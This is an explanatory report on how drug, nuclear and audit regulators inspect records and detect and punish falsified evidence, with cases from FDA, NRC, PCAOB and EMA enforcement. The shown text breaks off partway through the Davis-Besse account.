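In the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), FDA officials described how they inspect drug research. Inspectors visit the doctors who run trials, the sponsors, the contract companies that do much of the sponsors' work, and the boards that protect patients' rights. The statistics in that account are old, but the basic method is still to compare what the sponsor submitted with the records made at the trial site at the time.

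The FDA favors inspecting the sites that contributed most to the trial's result, often because they enrolled the most patients, and it follows up reports of misconduct. The medical reviewers working on the application help choose the sites and tell inspectors which data to examine most closely. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a decision about one drug, but because the sites aren't chosen at random, the inspection results can't be used to estimate how common poor records are across all trials.

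In the blood-pressure trial from earlier, an inspector might arrive with the readings the sponsor submitted for one hospital, which give a patient's pressure at week 12 as 128. The inspector looks for that visit in the patient's hospital chart, and also checks for the signed consent form and the record of which pills the patient received. If the chart shows 148, somebody copied the number wrongly or changed it. If there is no chart, the patient may not exist. At one site in 1997, inspectors found treatment records dated before the staff member concerned had started working there.

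At a laboratory that measures drug levels in blood samples, inspectors compare the measuring instrument's original output with the reported results and check whether staff repeated a test until they got the number they wanted. At a sponsor's offices, inspectors examine how the company supervised its trial sites and how it responded to problems it found.

The FDA gives each inspection one of three grades:

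- *No action indicated* means the inspector found nothing objectionable.
- *Voluntary action indicated* means there were problems that the site could correct itself.
- *Official action indicated* means there were major breaches that call for the FDA to act.

Of 302 US inspections of trial doctors in 1997, about 40% received the first grade, 56% the second and 3% the third. The most common problems were failing to follow the trial plan, mistakes with patients' consent and inadequate original records. When inspectors find a bad site, the FDA asks whether the problem could affect the whole trial. If not, reviewers can remove that site's data and see whether the drug still appears to work.

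Inspectors visit only a small share of sites. In the late 1990s the FDA's drug centre inspected about 350 trial doctors a year, roughly 1% of more than 30,000. The health department's inspector general also estimated in a 2007 report that about 1% of trial sites were inspected. Coverage is better for the trials that decide whether a drug gets approved. For 37 new drugs approved in 1997, inspectors visited 180 US sites, or about five per drug. But if a trial has 60 sites and inspectors visit five at random, each site has a 1 in 12 chance of a visit. Inspectors are more likely to catch a problem large enough to change the result if they choose the biggest sites, but they will probably miss a few invented patients at a small one.

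Congress spelled out the FDA's powers over research sites in a 2022 law and told the agency to explain what records it can ask for. The FDA published the final version of that explanation, *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections*, in December 2025.

### Unannounced inspections abroad

In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories that supply the United States. Most inspections of American factories were already unannounced, while foreign factories had received up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). That much notice gives a factory time to alter its records, but the FDA said it still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home. The agency also planned to tell its investigators to refuse hotels and transport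 arranged by the companies they inspect.

The policy grew out of a trial in India and China. By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 inspections in India under that trial, 94 unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that, according to an FDA official, the agency made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in the 2026 financial year than in the year before. Claud and Dormer (2025), in *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections*, warned that the results of these inspections could take years to compile and understand.

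This policy covers factories and not clinical trials. A surprise visit to a factory can expose falsified purity tests, but it can't show whether the drug works. The FDA announces some inspections to make sure the right records and staff are there, which is a real concern at a hospital where the trial doctor also sees other patients. A few days' notice would probably be enough for that. Trials abroad may need closer attention, since 17% of the FDA's foreign trial inspections in 1997 warranted further regulatory action, compared with 4% of domestic ones, though the FDA conducted only 36 foreign inspections that year. FDA officials have outlined steps to strengthen trial inspections, especially for foreign trials, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

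The FDA can keep a foreign factory's products out of the United States, but it can't send police into the factory. It also requests records remotely. The agency has sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that refused such requests, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

### Resident inspectors and sworn letters

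Every US nuclear plant has at least two NRC inspectors who work there full time. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch staff test and repair important equipment. They can therefore compare the plant's paperwork with what they have seen. An FDA inspector who arrives after a trial has ended cannot make that comparison.

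Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, require the licensee to give resident inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Inspectors must have "immediate unfettered access" to the plant, equal to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. However, under a 1980 legal opinion, the NRC accepts that a licensee can require visiting inspectors to have an escort in radiation areas and around vital equipment.

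The NRC can also demand written answers under oath by sending a 50.54(f) letter, named after the rule that allows it. The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* explains that the agency uses the answers to decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence. A senior officer, such as the vice president in charge of the plant, signs the reply before a notary. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, for example, the NRC used these letters to tell US plants to reassess the earthquakes and floods they might face.

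A sworn letter requires a named executive to take responsibility for the answer, which gives that person a strong reason to check with the engineers before signing. The answer can still be wrong, because the licensee does the calculations and an engineer who has made an honest mistake will swear to it in good faith.

### The 2026 cut in reactor inspections

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest changes to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began in 2000. The process is the agency's system for inspecting and rating working reactors. The NRC (2026) estimated that the changes would reduce "baseline inspection hours" by 38%. These are the hours spent on routine checks that every plant gets however well it performs, not on extra inspections after an accident or a poor rating. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors.

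The figure comes from the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in which staff compared average yearly hours at a typical site before and after the changes.

| Type of inspection | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
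| Performance data, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The 38% includes cuts the NRC had already made in 2025, such as telling inspectors to check the minimum number of items on each list instead of the usual number. It also includes security inspections, which the commissioners decided on separately. Without those, the cut is about 37%.

The final cut may be larger than 38%, because the commissioners changed two parts of the staff's plan. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they decided to hold a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. They also kept a team inspection of how each plant finds and fixes its own problems, which the staff had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and less frequent. According to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by NRC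 engineers Obadina and Siwy, the change to the engineering inspection saves about 117 hours a year, and keeping the team inspection adds back 35. That would bring the total to 1,163 hours, a cut of about 42%, unless the NRC uses the time for other inspections. The new inspection procedures were due to take effect on July 1, 2026.

The NRC mainly argues that reactors have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to serious accidents has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Staff also found that some inspections took many hours and found few problems. The agency was also following Executive Order 14300 and a 2024 law requiring it to look for efficiencies.

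This evidence supports some reduction in inspections, but it doesn't show how much is safe. Plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them at the old level, and those inspections may have contributed. Even an inspection that finds nothing may have made the licensee more careful. The staff acknowledged that without large team inspections "some latent issues may be missed" and that inspectors might be slower to notice early signs of decline.

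Two of the commissioners who voted for the plan had serious doubts about parts of it. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, called the staff's account of past inspection hours somewhat misleading. The account implied that hours had stayed fairly constant since 2000, but they rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. The NRC is now moving staff from oversight to licensing, and Crowell recalled that before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the agency had paid too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to those already running.

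Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, worried that the changes would make the NRC rely more on licensees to find their own faults and would overload resident inspectors, who are taking on work that visiting specialists used to do. According to the NRC, seven resident offices were already less than 90% staffed in 2025.

Critics outside the commission focused on the agency's independence. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen reports that Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that Japan had let the owner of the Fukushima plant police itself before the 2011 disaster. Stephen Burns, another former commissioner, was less alarmed, saying that a reduction wasn't wrong in itself but that the NRC had to evaluate its effects. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had made significant safety findings that plants had missed, but the employee did not expect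 the cuts to cause a major accident.

The reduction in engineering inspections is the hardest part of the cut to defend. Data on shutdowns show how well a plant copes with normal operation, but a design flaw in an emergency pump may stay hidden until an emergency. Marzano made this point in his vote and wanted to keep the inspection annual. Inspections don't always find such flaws, as the San Onofre case showed, but one visit every three years gives inspectors fewer chances to find them.

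The commissioners also approved a higher threshold for publishing minor findings. Under the staff's plan, a problem generally appears in an inspection report as a finding only if it had an actual effect, such as putting safety equipment out of action. If a fault only reduces the safety margin, the licensee must still fix it, but the public may not hear about it. A fall in published findings after 2026 will therefore not be good evidence that plants have improved.

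Security inspections are changing in a similar direction. Every three years the NRC stages mock attacks on each plant to test its guards. After the current round, it plans to watch exercises that licensees run themselves, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the change. A company that designs its own test can make it easier to pass, so the rigor of the exercises will depend largely on how closely the NRC controls the scenarios.

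The NRC plans to assess the effects of the new inspection programme by December 2028, and the commissioners told staff that they could increase inspections again if safety declines significantly.

### Audit papers in China and Hong Kong

An auditor's working papers record which tests the auditor did, what evidence the tests produced and why the auditor accepted it. Audit firms must keep them for seven years and show them to PCAOB inspectors. A firm that refuses can lose its registration, which it needs to audit companies listed in the United States.

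For more than a decade, this threat didn't work in China. Chinese authorities blocked inspections of audit firms in mainland China and restricted them in Hong Kong, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. If the PCAOB had struck off the firms, many large Chinese companies with shares in New York would have struggled to find an auditor, which would also have hurt American investors. A 2013 agreement to share documents for investigations did not lead to regular inspections.

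Congress then put pressure on the companies through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally declared that it could not properly inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, so companies such as Alibaba risked losing their US listings.

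In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and interview the auditors. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China would honor the agreement. They inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland China firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access and withdrew its declaration. Later that month Congress shortened the three years to two.

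The timing strongly suggests that the threat of delisting changed China's position, since years of negotiation without it had failed. The inspections were also useful, because they found Part I.A deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. The PCAOB said this was in line with its first inspections in other countries.

PCAOB inspectors returned in 2023 and 2024, and by mid-2025 the board had not declared mainland China or Hong Kong closed again. It can do so at any time if China obstructs an inspection, which would restart the two-year countdown to a trading ban.

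## How is falsified evidence detected and punished?

An inspector who can see every record still has to work out which ones are false. Record-keeping rules make this easier, because anyone who fakes a result must also fake the records that support it. Investigators compare the original records with what the company submitted, look for patterns that real measurements wouldn't produce, or repeat the test.

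### Record-keeping rules

In drug research, a record should be attributable (it shows who made it), legible, contemporaneous (made at the time), original and accurate. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) explains how the FDA applies these principles to generic drugs. FDA rules also require computer systems to keep an audit trail, a log of who created, changed or deleted each entry and when. If a nurse changes a blood pressure reading from 148 to 128 three months after the visit, the log keeps both numbers, the nurse's name and the date. The nurse may have had a good reason, but the log lets an inspector see the change and ask about it.

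Laboratories must also keep samples of the drugs they test. In the 1980s some generic drug companies secretly tested the brand-name drug instead of their own copy, and so passed. The FDA can now check a retained sample to see which drug was in the study.

These rules are much less effective against someone who makes up a reading on the day and signs it, because the log will accurately record the false number. Investigators then have to look for evidence elsewhere.

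### Faked tests of generic drugs

A company that wants to sell a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials. It usually has to show that its copy is bioequivalent to the brand-name drug, meaning that about the same amount reaches the blood at about the same speed. Healthy volunteers take each drug on a different occasion, and a laboratory measures the concentration in their blood over the following hours. For the copy to pass, the 90% confidence interval for the average ratio of its result to the brand's (a range of plausible values for the true ratio) must normally lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

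Companies often hire contract laboratories for these studies. In November 2019, FDA inspectors visited one, Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad, India. They asked Synchron to analyze the two halves of a 72-person study separately, and the FDA later reported the peak concentration results in a letter to the company.

| Volunteers | Ratio of copy to brand | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
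| 1 to 41 | 1.36 | 1.16 to 1.59 | Fails |
| 42 to 72 | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.89 | Fails |
| All 72 | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.19 | Passes |

The copy produced higher peaks than the brand in the first half of the study and lower ones in the second, so the differences cancelled out. Natural variation between people would be spread through the whole group and wouldn't reverse at the midpoint. The ratio of the copy's peaks to the brand's in the second half is also close to 1 ÷ 1.36, the result the laboratory would get by repeating the first half with the two drugs' samples swapped.

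Inspectors also found 16 pairs of volunteers whose concentrations rose and fell almost identically. Each pair had one person from each half, and a loose notebook at the laboratory listed 14 of the pairs. Synchron said a freezer worker had used the notebook to track pre-dose samples that needed retesting. But 66 volunteers had such samples and the page listed only 28 volunteers. For 13 of those 28, the worker had never taken the relevant samples out of the freezer. In 2021 the FDA rejected studies by Synchron and another Indian laboratory, Panexcell.

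### How investigators spot copied curves

Investigators compare two volunteers by calculating the percentage difference between the drug concentrations in their blood at each time point. When a laboratory tests the same blood sample twice, the usual standard accepts a difference of up to 20%. If two volunteers' results agree that closely at almost every time point, the results look like two measurements of one person's blood.

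In one study by Synapse Labs, in Pune, a pair of results agreed within 20% at 13 of the 15 time points with reliable measurements. Synapse objected that the two differed by 183% at the last time point, but the FDA replied that the concentrations there were too low to measure reliably.

Suppose two unrelated volunteers had a 30% chance of having drug concentrations within 20% of each other at any one time point. If the 15 points were independent, the chance of agreement at 13 or more would be about 1 in 115,000. Even among the 2,556 pairs in a study of 72 people, one such match would be surprising. But the points aren't independent. A drug's concentration tends to rise and fall in a similar way in everyone, and someone with a high reading at one hour will probably have a high one at the next. The true chance is therefore higher and depends on the drug.

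Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool*, note that there is still no formal test for duplicated curves, although programs exist to compare them. The FDA partly compensates for this by checking studies of the same drug at other laboratories. If close matches appear at only one laboratory, the drug is unlikely to be the cause.

Investigators also look at how a result changes as a study goes on. In another study, Synapse dosed the volunteers in four groups. The first three groups had ratios of 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22 for total exposure to the drug, and the study would have failed on their data alone. The fourth group's ratio was 0.83, which brought the combined result within the limits. In the earlier study with the closely matching pair, Synapse had also replaced valid measurements with new ones, without which the study would have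 failed.

Synapse pointed out that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it before without detecting these problems, which is a fair criticism of the inspections but does little to defend the data.

A regulator can also compare studies that no single sponsor would see together. Raptim Research, near Mumbai, tested how drugs pass through donated human skin. FDA analysts found that its studies for different sponsors reported nearly identical results from different donors. Raptim hired an outside auditor, who reported no evidence that the laboratory had reused samples. The FDA (2025) answered that it would not expect a laboratory to document how it falsified data, and the auditor had not explained the matching results.

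The most direct check is to repeat the test. FDA investigators collected 2,392 blood plasma samples from a study of a generic version of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, and measured them in the agency's own laboratory. According to *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO* (2025), comparing these measurements with the contract laboratory's results suggested that the laboratory had altered the volume of plasma it tested, probably to make the generic's peak concentration look lower. Retesting works only if the samples still exist and are genuine.

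Careful fabrication may leave none of these signs. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes an audit in which the journal *Anaesthesia* identified false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which it had individual patients' data. The journal's editors often asked for this data because they were already suspicious, so the figure isn't an estimate for medicine as a whole. Where they had only summary results, they identified false data in about 2% of trials, which suggests that fraud is much harder to detect without patient-level data.

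### What happens to the drugs

French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad had manipulated volunteers' heart tracings over at least five years. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that it could not trust the site's trials in general. In 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines, but not about 300 others for which companies had sound data from elsewhere, according to EMA's *GVK Biosciences*. The agency had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

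Heart tracings monitor volunteers' safety and don't determine whether a generic passes, so the EMA was punishing the site for false records that may not have changed any result. But so many staff had taken part in the falsification for so long that it would be hard to justify accepting the site's other records.

The EMA reviewed more than 400 medicines tested by Synapse Labs and recommended suspending many of them, as *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* reports. National authorities could delay suspending essential medicines for up to two years.

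In the United States, a generic drug whose data are rejected often stays on sale but loses the rating that lets pharmacists substitute it for the brand. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating* put the number of applications affected by the Synchron and Panexcell cases at 100 to 200. Sponsors had to repeat the studies elsewhere to regain the rating, so they bear most of the cost, even though they may have known nothing about the fraud. That gives them a reason to choose laboratories carefully, but a sponsor that saw only its own study couldn't have found the copying at Raptim.

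### The Application Integrity Policy

The FDA has a harsher procedure, the Application Integrity Policy, for companies that try to corrupt its reviews. It adopted the policy after investigators found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug companies and that eleven companies had submitted falsified data. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) sets out the procedure.

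The FDA generally stops its scientific review of the affected applications while it checks whether their data is reliable. If it finds that an application's data is unreliable because of fraud, it normally refuses or withdraws approval, even if the company offers sound replacement data. The company has to submit a new application, and its chief executive or another top official must certify that it is true. The company must also remove the people involved from this work and bring in outside consultants, who send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time. FDA inspectors then return to check.

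Refusing replacement data helps deter falsification, because a company that could submit good data after getting caught would lose little by trying false data first.

The FDA now rarely uses its Application Integrity Policy. The *Application Integrity Policy List* names 11 firms, five of them out of business, and the agency last added one in October 2011. Instead of using the policy against contract laboratories, it has written to them, rejected their studies and told sponsors to repeat the studies.

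### Zolgensma

The FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a severe muscle-wasting disease in young children, on May 24, 2019. The BMJ reported that the therapy's manufacturer, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, had known since March that some data in its application had been manipulated but did not tell the FDA until June 28. The agency said it would have delayed approval if it had known.

The false results came from animal tests that supported a manufacturing process. They were a small part of the product testing data, and the FDA kept the drug on the market because the human trials showed that its benefits outweighed its risks. Novartis (2019) described the disclosure as voluntary and said it was fully confident in the drug. The company announced in 2020 that the FDA had closed the matter without a penalty.

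In 2010 the FDA proposed requiring sponsors to report suspected falsification within 45 days, but it had not adopted the rule by 2019. A 45-day deadline starting in March would have passed before the approval.

### Misconduct that journals don't mention

Doctors who read about a trial in a journal may never learn what FDA inspectors found. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned the problems, and he found no later corrections or retractions that did.

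Seife's study covers only the trials he could identify from heavily redacted FDA documents, so it doesn't show how common misconduct is. Some of the problems may also have been too small to change a trial's result, but readers can't judge that if the published papers don't mention them.

### False reactor records

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information a licensee gives the NRC, and the records it must keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. A licensee can break this rule through an honest mistake. A licensee must also tell the NRC within two working days if it identifies information with significant implications for public safety, a far shorter deadline than the FDA proposed for drug companies.

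The rule on deliberate misconduct, 10 CFR 50.5, also covers individuals, including employees of contractors and suppliers. It prohibits them from knowingly giving the NRC or a licensee information that is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. Covering suppliers matters because a licensee often depends on their records for facts it can't easily check, such as how a factory made a steel part decades earlier.

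The Creusot forge in France, then owned by the nuclear company Areva, made large steel parts for reactors. Tests on parts of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville found too much carbon, which can make steel less tough. The French nuclear regulator then told Areva to review the forge's past work. In 2016 Areva reported irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files going back to 1965. The irregularities included inconsistencies, altered figures and omissions in test results and manufacturing details. About 50 of the files concerned parts in working French reactors.

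One part was in a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor. The forge had not cut enough metal from one end of the steel block, where impurities collect, and had left this out of the file it sent for approval. The reactor stayed shut for almost two years. The regulator allowed it to restart in 2018 after further tests showed the steel was strong enough.

Regulators and customers had relied on these files for decades. A false test result for a steel part looks much like a true one, and nobody can easily cut a sample from a working reactor to check. The investigators found the irregularities by examining the forge's internal records.

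### Signed accounts and BF Borgers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also confirm having told the auditors about any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in financial controls. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing it doesn't meet the law's requirements can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

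Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive they charged under this law, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

Auditors can falsify evidence too. The SEC (2024) found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers described planning meetings and reviews by senior auditors that never took place. The firm's work appeared in more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of them included work that broke PCAOB standards.

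The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Together, the penalties came to only about $9,000 per filing. The SEC also permanently barred both from auditing public companies, which probably hurt them more. Trump Media, Donald Trump's media company, had hired the firm 37 days before the charges, according to ABC News' *The SEC charges Trump Media's newly hired auditing firm with 'massive fraud'*, but the charges did not concern the firm's work for Trump Media.

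### Do the penalties deter?

| | Drugs | Nuclear power | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the product or accounts | Regulator rejects the data and may withdraw approval | Reactor may stay shut until the licensee has sound evidence | Company may need a new audit |
| Penalties for companies | Halted reviews, prosecution | Fines of more than $300,000 per violation per day, loss of licence | Fines, loss of the right to audit public companies |
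| Penalties for individuals | Bans from running trials or from the drug industry, prison | Bans from NRC-licensed work, prison | Bans from auditing or running public companies, prison |

The best evidence on deterrence comes from finance. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If that is right, the penalty would have to be more than three times the profit to deter fraud, because a company would pay it only about a third of the time.

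Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputations as through legal penalties. The prospect of such losses probably discourages companies that hope to stay in business for a long time, but it is less of a threat to an executive who expects to leave before anyone finds out.

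The record on deterrence is less encouraging for drugs. The FDA rejected data from a contract laboratory in 2011, and then from others in 2016, 2021, 2024 and 2025. These cases show that the threat of losing all their business didn't deter some laboratories, but they can't show how many others it kept honest. Punishment was also slow. The FDA rejected Synchron's and Raptim's data nearly two years after the laboratories were inspected. For reactors, known cases are too few to measure deterrence.

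In September 2026, Raptim was still the latest laboratory listed on FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* page. That month, senior officials wrote in FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026) that the agency must be able to validate trial data wherever it comes from, and that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect.

The FDA has also sent more warning letters. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 303 about drugs and biological products in the 2025 financial year, up from 190 the year before. But 143 of these followed reviews of websites, labels or advertising, and only 16 went to trial doctors or sponsors after inspections of their research. The total is therefore weak evidence of whether the FDA is catching more falsified trials.

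In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more prescription drugs itself for impurities and other quality problems (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). It had previously tested only a sample from time to time. The new tests could expose a factory that falsifies its purity results, but they can't show whether a laboratory swapped blood samples in the study that got a drug approved.

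## How did faulty submissions get past the NRC?

NRC staff missed serious problems at two plants, Maine Yankee and Davis-Besse. At Maine Yankee, they approved a safety code with conditions but never checked whether the licensee met them. At Davis-Besse, the licensee lied about its inspections, but NRC staff had also seen signs of damage for years without understanding them.

### Maine Yankee

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, licensed the Maine Yankee reactor in 1972 to produce up to 2,440 megawatts of heat in its core. The NRC raised the limit to 2,630 megawatts in 1978 and 2,700 in 1989. A core that runs at higher power gives off more decay heat after it shuts down, so the licensee had to show that the emergency cooling would still be sufficient. For both increases, the licensee used a method developed in the 1970s by Combustion Engineering, the reactor's designer.

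After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC staff worried that a small break in a pipe might be more dangerous than a large one. They asked licensees to submit a better method for analyzing small breaks and, within a year of its approval, calculations for their own plants.

Maine Yankee's contractor, Yankee Atomic, developed a code called RELAP5YA. The licensee submitted it in 1983, and the NRC approved it in January 1989 with 12 conditions. For example, the licensee had to justify how it divided the reactor into volumes for the simulation and test enough break sizes to find the worst one.

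That May, the plant's licensing supervisor told the NRC's project manager, Patrick Sears, by phone that the new model was "operational" and that the company would use it for the next load of fuel. Three days later, Sears wrote in a letter that "this constitutes implementation" and closed the item. Thompson (1997) reprints the letter in *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee*. The NRC had asked for calculations it could review, but Sears accepted a phone call instead. Two months later, the agency approved the increase to 2,700 megawatts.

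The company did not use RELAP5YA for the next load of fuel. Yankee Atomic did not finish the plant's analysis until 1993, and the licensee never submitted it for review.

The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1998) explains what was wrong with Yankee Atomic's analysis. The NRC had approved the computer code RELAP5YA for breaks of up to 0.7 square feet, but in Yankee Atomic's model of the plant the results became unstable as the break got bigger, and the calculation stopped at 0.35 square feet. The fuel cladding was hottest for a break of 0.15 square feet and cooler for the larger breaks the engineers could run, so they concluded that 0.15 was the worst case. But the old method had put the worst small break at about 0.5 square feet, which the new model couldn't reach.

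### The anonymous letter

In December 1995, someone claiming to work at Yankee Atomic sent a three-page letter and 128 pages of documents to the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Probe of Maine Nuclear Plant*. The writer alleged that RELAP5YA had originally calculated a cladding temperature above the 2,200°F limit, and that the company had changed the inputs until the result came down. The writer also claimed that company officials had discussed timing their request to raise the plant's power so that it would reach a lenient NRC reviewer before Christmas, when staff would be least vigilant. The licensee filed the request after Christmas, on December 28, 1988.

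The NRC sent a team to Yankee Atomic a week after it learned of the allegations. The team spent four days reading documents and interviewing engineers, and the NRC concluded that the licensee had not met five of the 12 conditions. On January 3, 1996, the agency cut the plant's limit back to 2,440 megawatts.

The order (Federal Register, 1996) explains why the NRC considered that level safe. The licensee had used approved methods to analyze large breaks and other accidents at up to 2,700 megawatts. For small breaks, the old method had given a peak cladding temperature of only 1,348°F at 2,630 megawatts, and reducing the reactor's power added further safety margin.

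### The inspector general's nine findings

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, investigated how the staff had missed the problem. Thompson lists the nine conclusions of the May 1996 report, which in brief were:

1. Staff reviewed the RELAP5YA method separately from its use at Maine Yankee, although they normally reviewed a code and its use together.
2. They did not follow up on the approval, and until December 1995 they didn't know that the licensee had broken five conditions.
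3. The project manager closed the item without asking technical staff to review it, and his letter was vague.
4. None of the NRC staff who were sent copies of the letter questioned it.
5. Project managers, technical managers and senior officials missed several chances to correct the mistake, including a 1989 review of the post-Three Mile Island items.
6. Project managers did not follow up on promises the licensee had made in conversation about the small-break analysis.
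7. The NRC had no formal system for tracking licensees' commitments.
8. It had no policy on keeping records of conversations with licensees. One former project manager avoided taking notes and destroyed any he did take.
9. Staff relied on the licensee to follow the rules, and it didn't.

Reviewing the code separately from its use probably did the most damage. Staff who reviewed the code in 1989 could not have known that it would stop at 0.35 square feet, because Yankee Atomic had not yet done that analysis. To cover this, the conditions required the licensee to show later that the code worked for its plant. But nobody at the NRC was responsible for checking that the evidence arrived, and after Sears's letter the agency's records showed the work as finished. A list of the 12 conditions, with a due date and a staff member assigned to each, would have shown within a year or two that the evidence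 was missing.

Sears later petitioned the NRC himself. According to the NRC's *Issuance of Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1997), he said that the supervisor's statement on the phone had been false. He also said that the NRC had never inspected a company's use of safety codes until he did so at Yankee Atomic in 1992, and that he was later told to stop. The NRC did not agree to his request that it inspect every user of RELAP codes, but it accepted that it should inspect such codes more often.

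### How the investigation ended

The NRC's Office of Investigations concluded that Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic had broken the rules willfully. NRC staff disagreed, saying the companies had used poor judgment but acted in good faith. They pointed out that Yankee Atomic's technical report openly stated that the analysis stopped at 0.35 square feet, and that the licensee had cited this report in a document it sent to the NRC. That is a reasonable argument against deliberate deceit, but it also means NRC staff could have found the problem by asking for the report.

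In October 1998 the NRC judged the main violations to be of "very significant regulatory concern" but imposed no fine. By then the plant had closed, its managers had been replaced, and the company ran no other reactors. The NRC (1998) told Yankee Atomic that its engineers had caused the violations, but took no further action against it or the firm that had bought its engineering business.

Later analysis showed that the gap had not made the plant unsafe, because a large break was the worst case after all. The wider inspection that followed the letter found more worrying faults, including a wire that had apparently been cut since 1991 and would have kept an emergency pump from starting automatically. According to the NRC (2008), the owners closed the plant in 1997 partly because they didn't want to pay for the improvements it needed.

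### Davis-Besse

The cooling water at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles, most of which held control rods, passed through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In early 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could blow the nozzle out of the lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

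In August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin asking the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Ten reactors met the deadline, and one got a short extension because it had been shut down for part of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002.

FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 showed the plant was safe. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. Prosecutors alleged that engineers had claimed to have inspected parts of the lid they couldn't reach and sent photographs with misleading captions.

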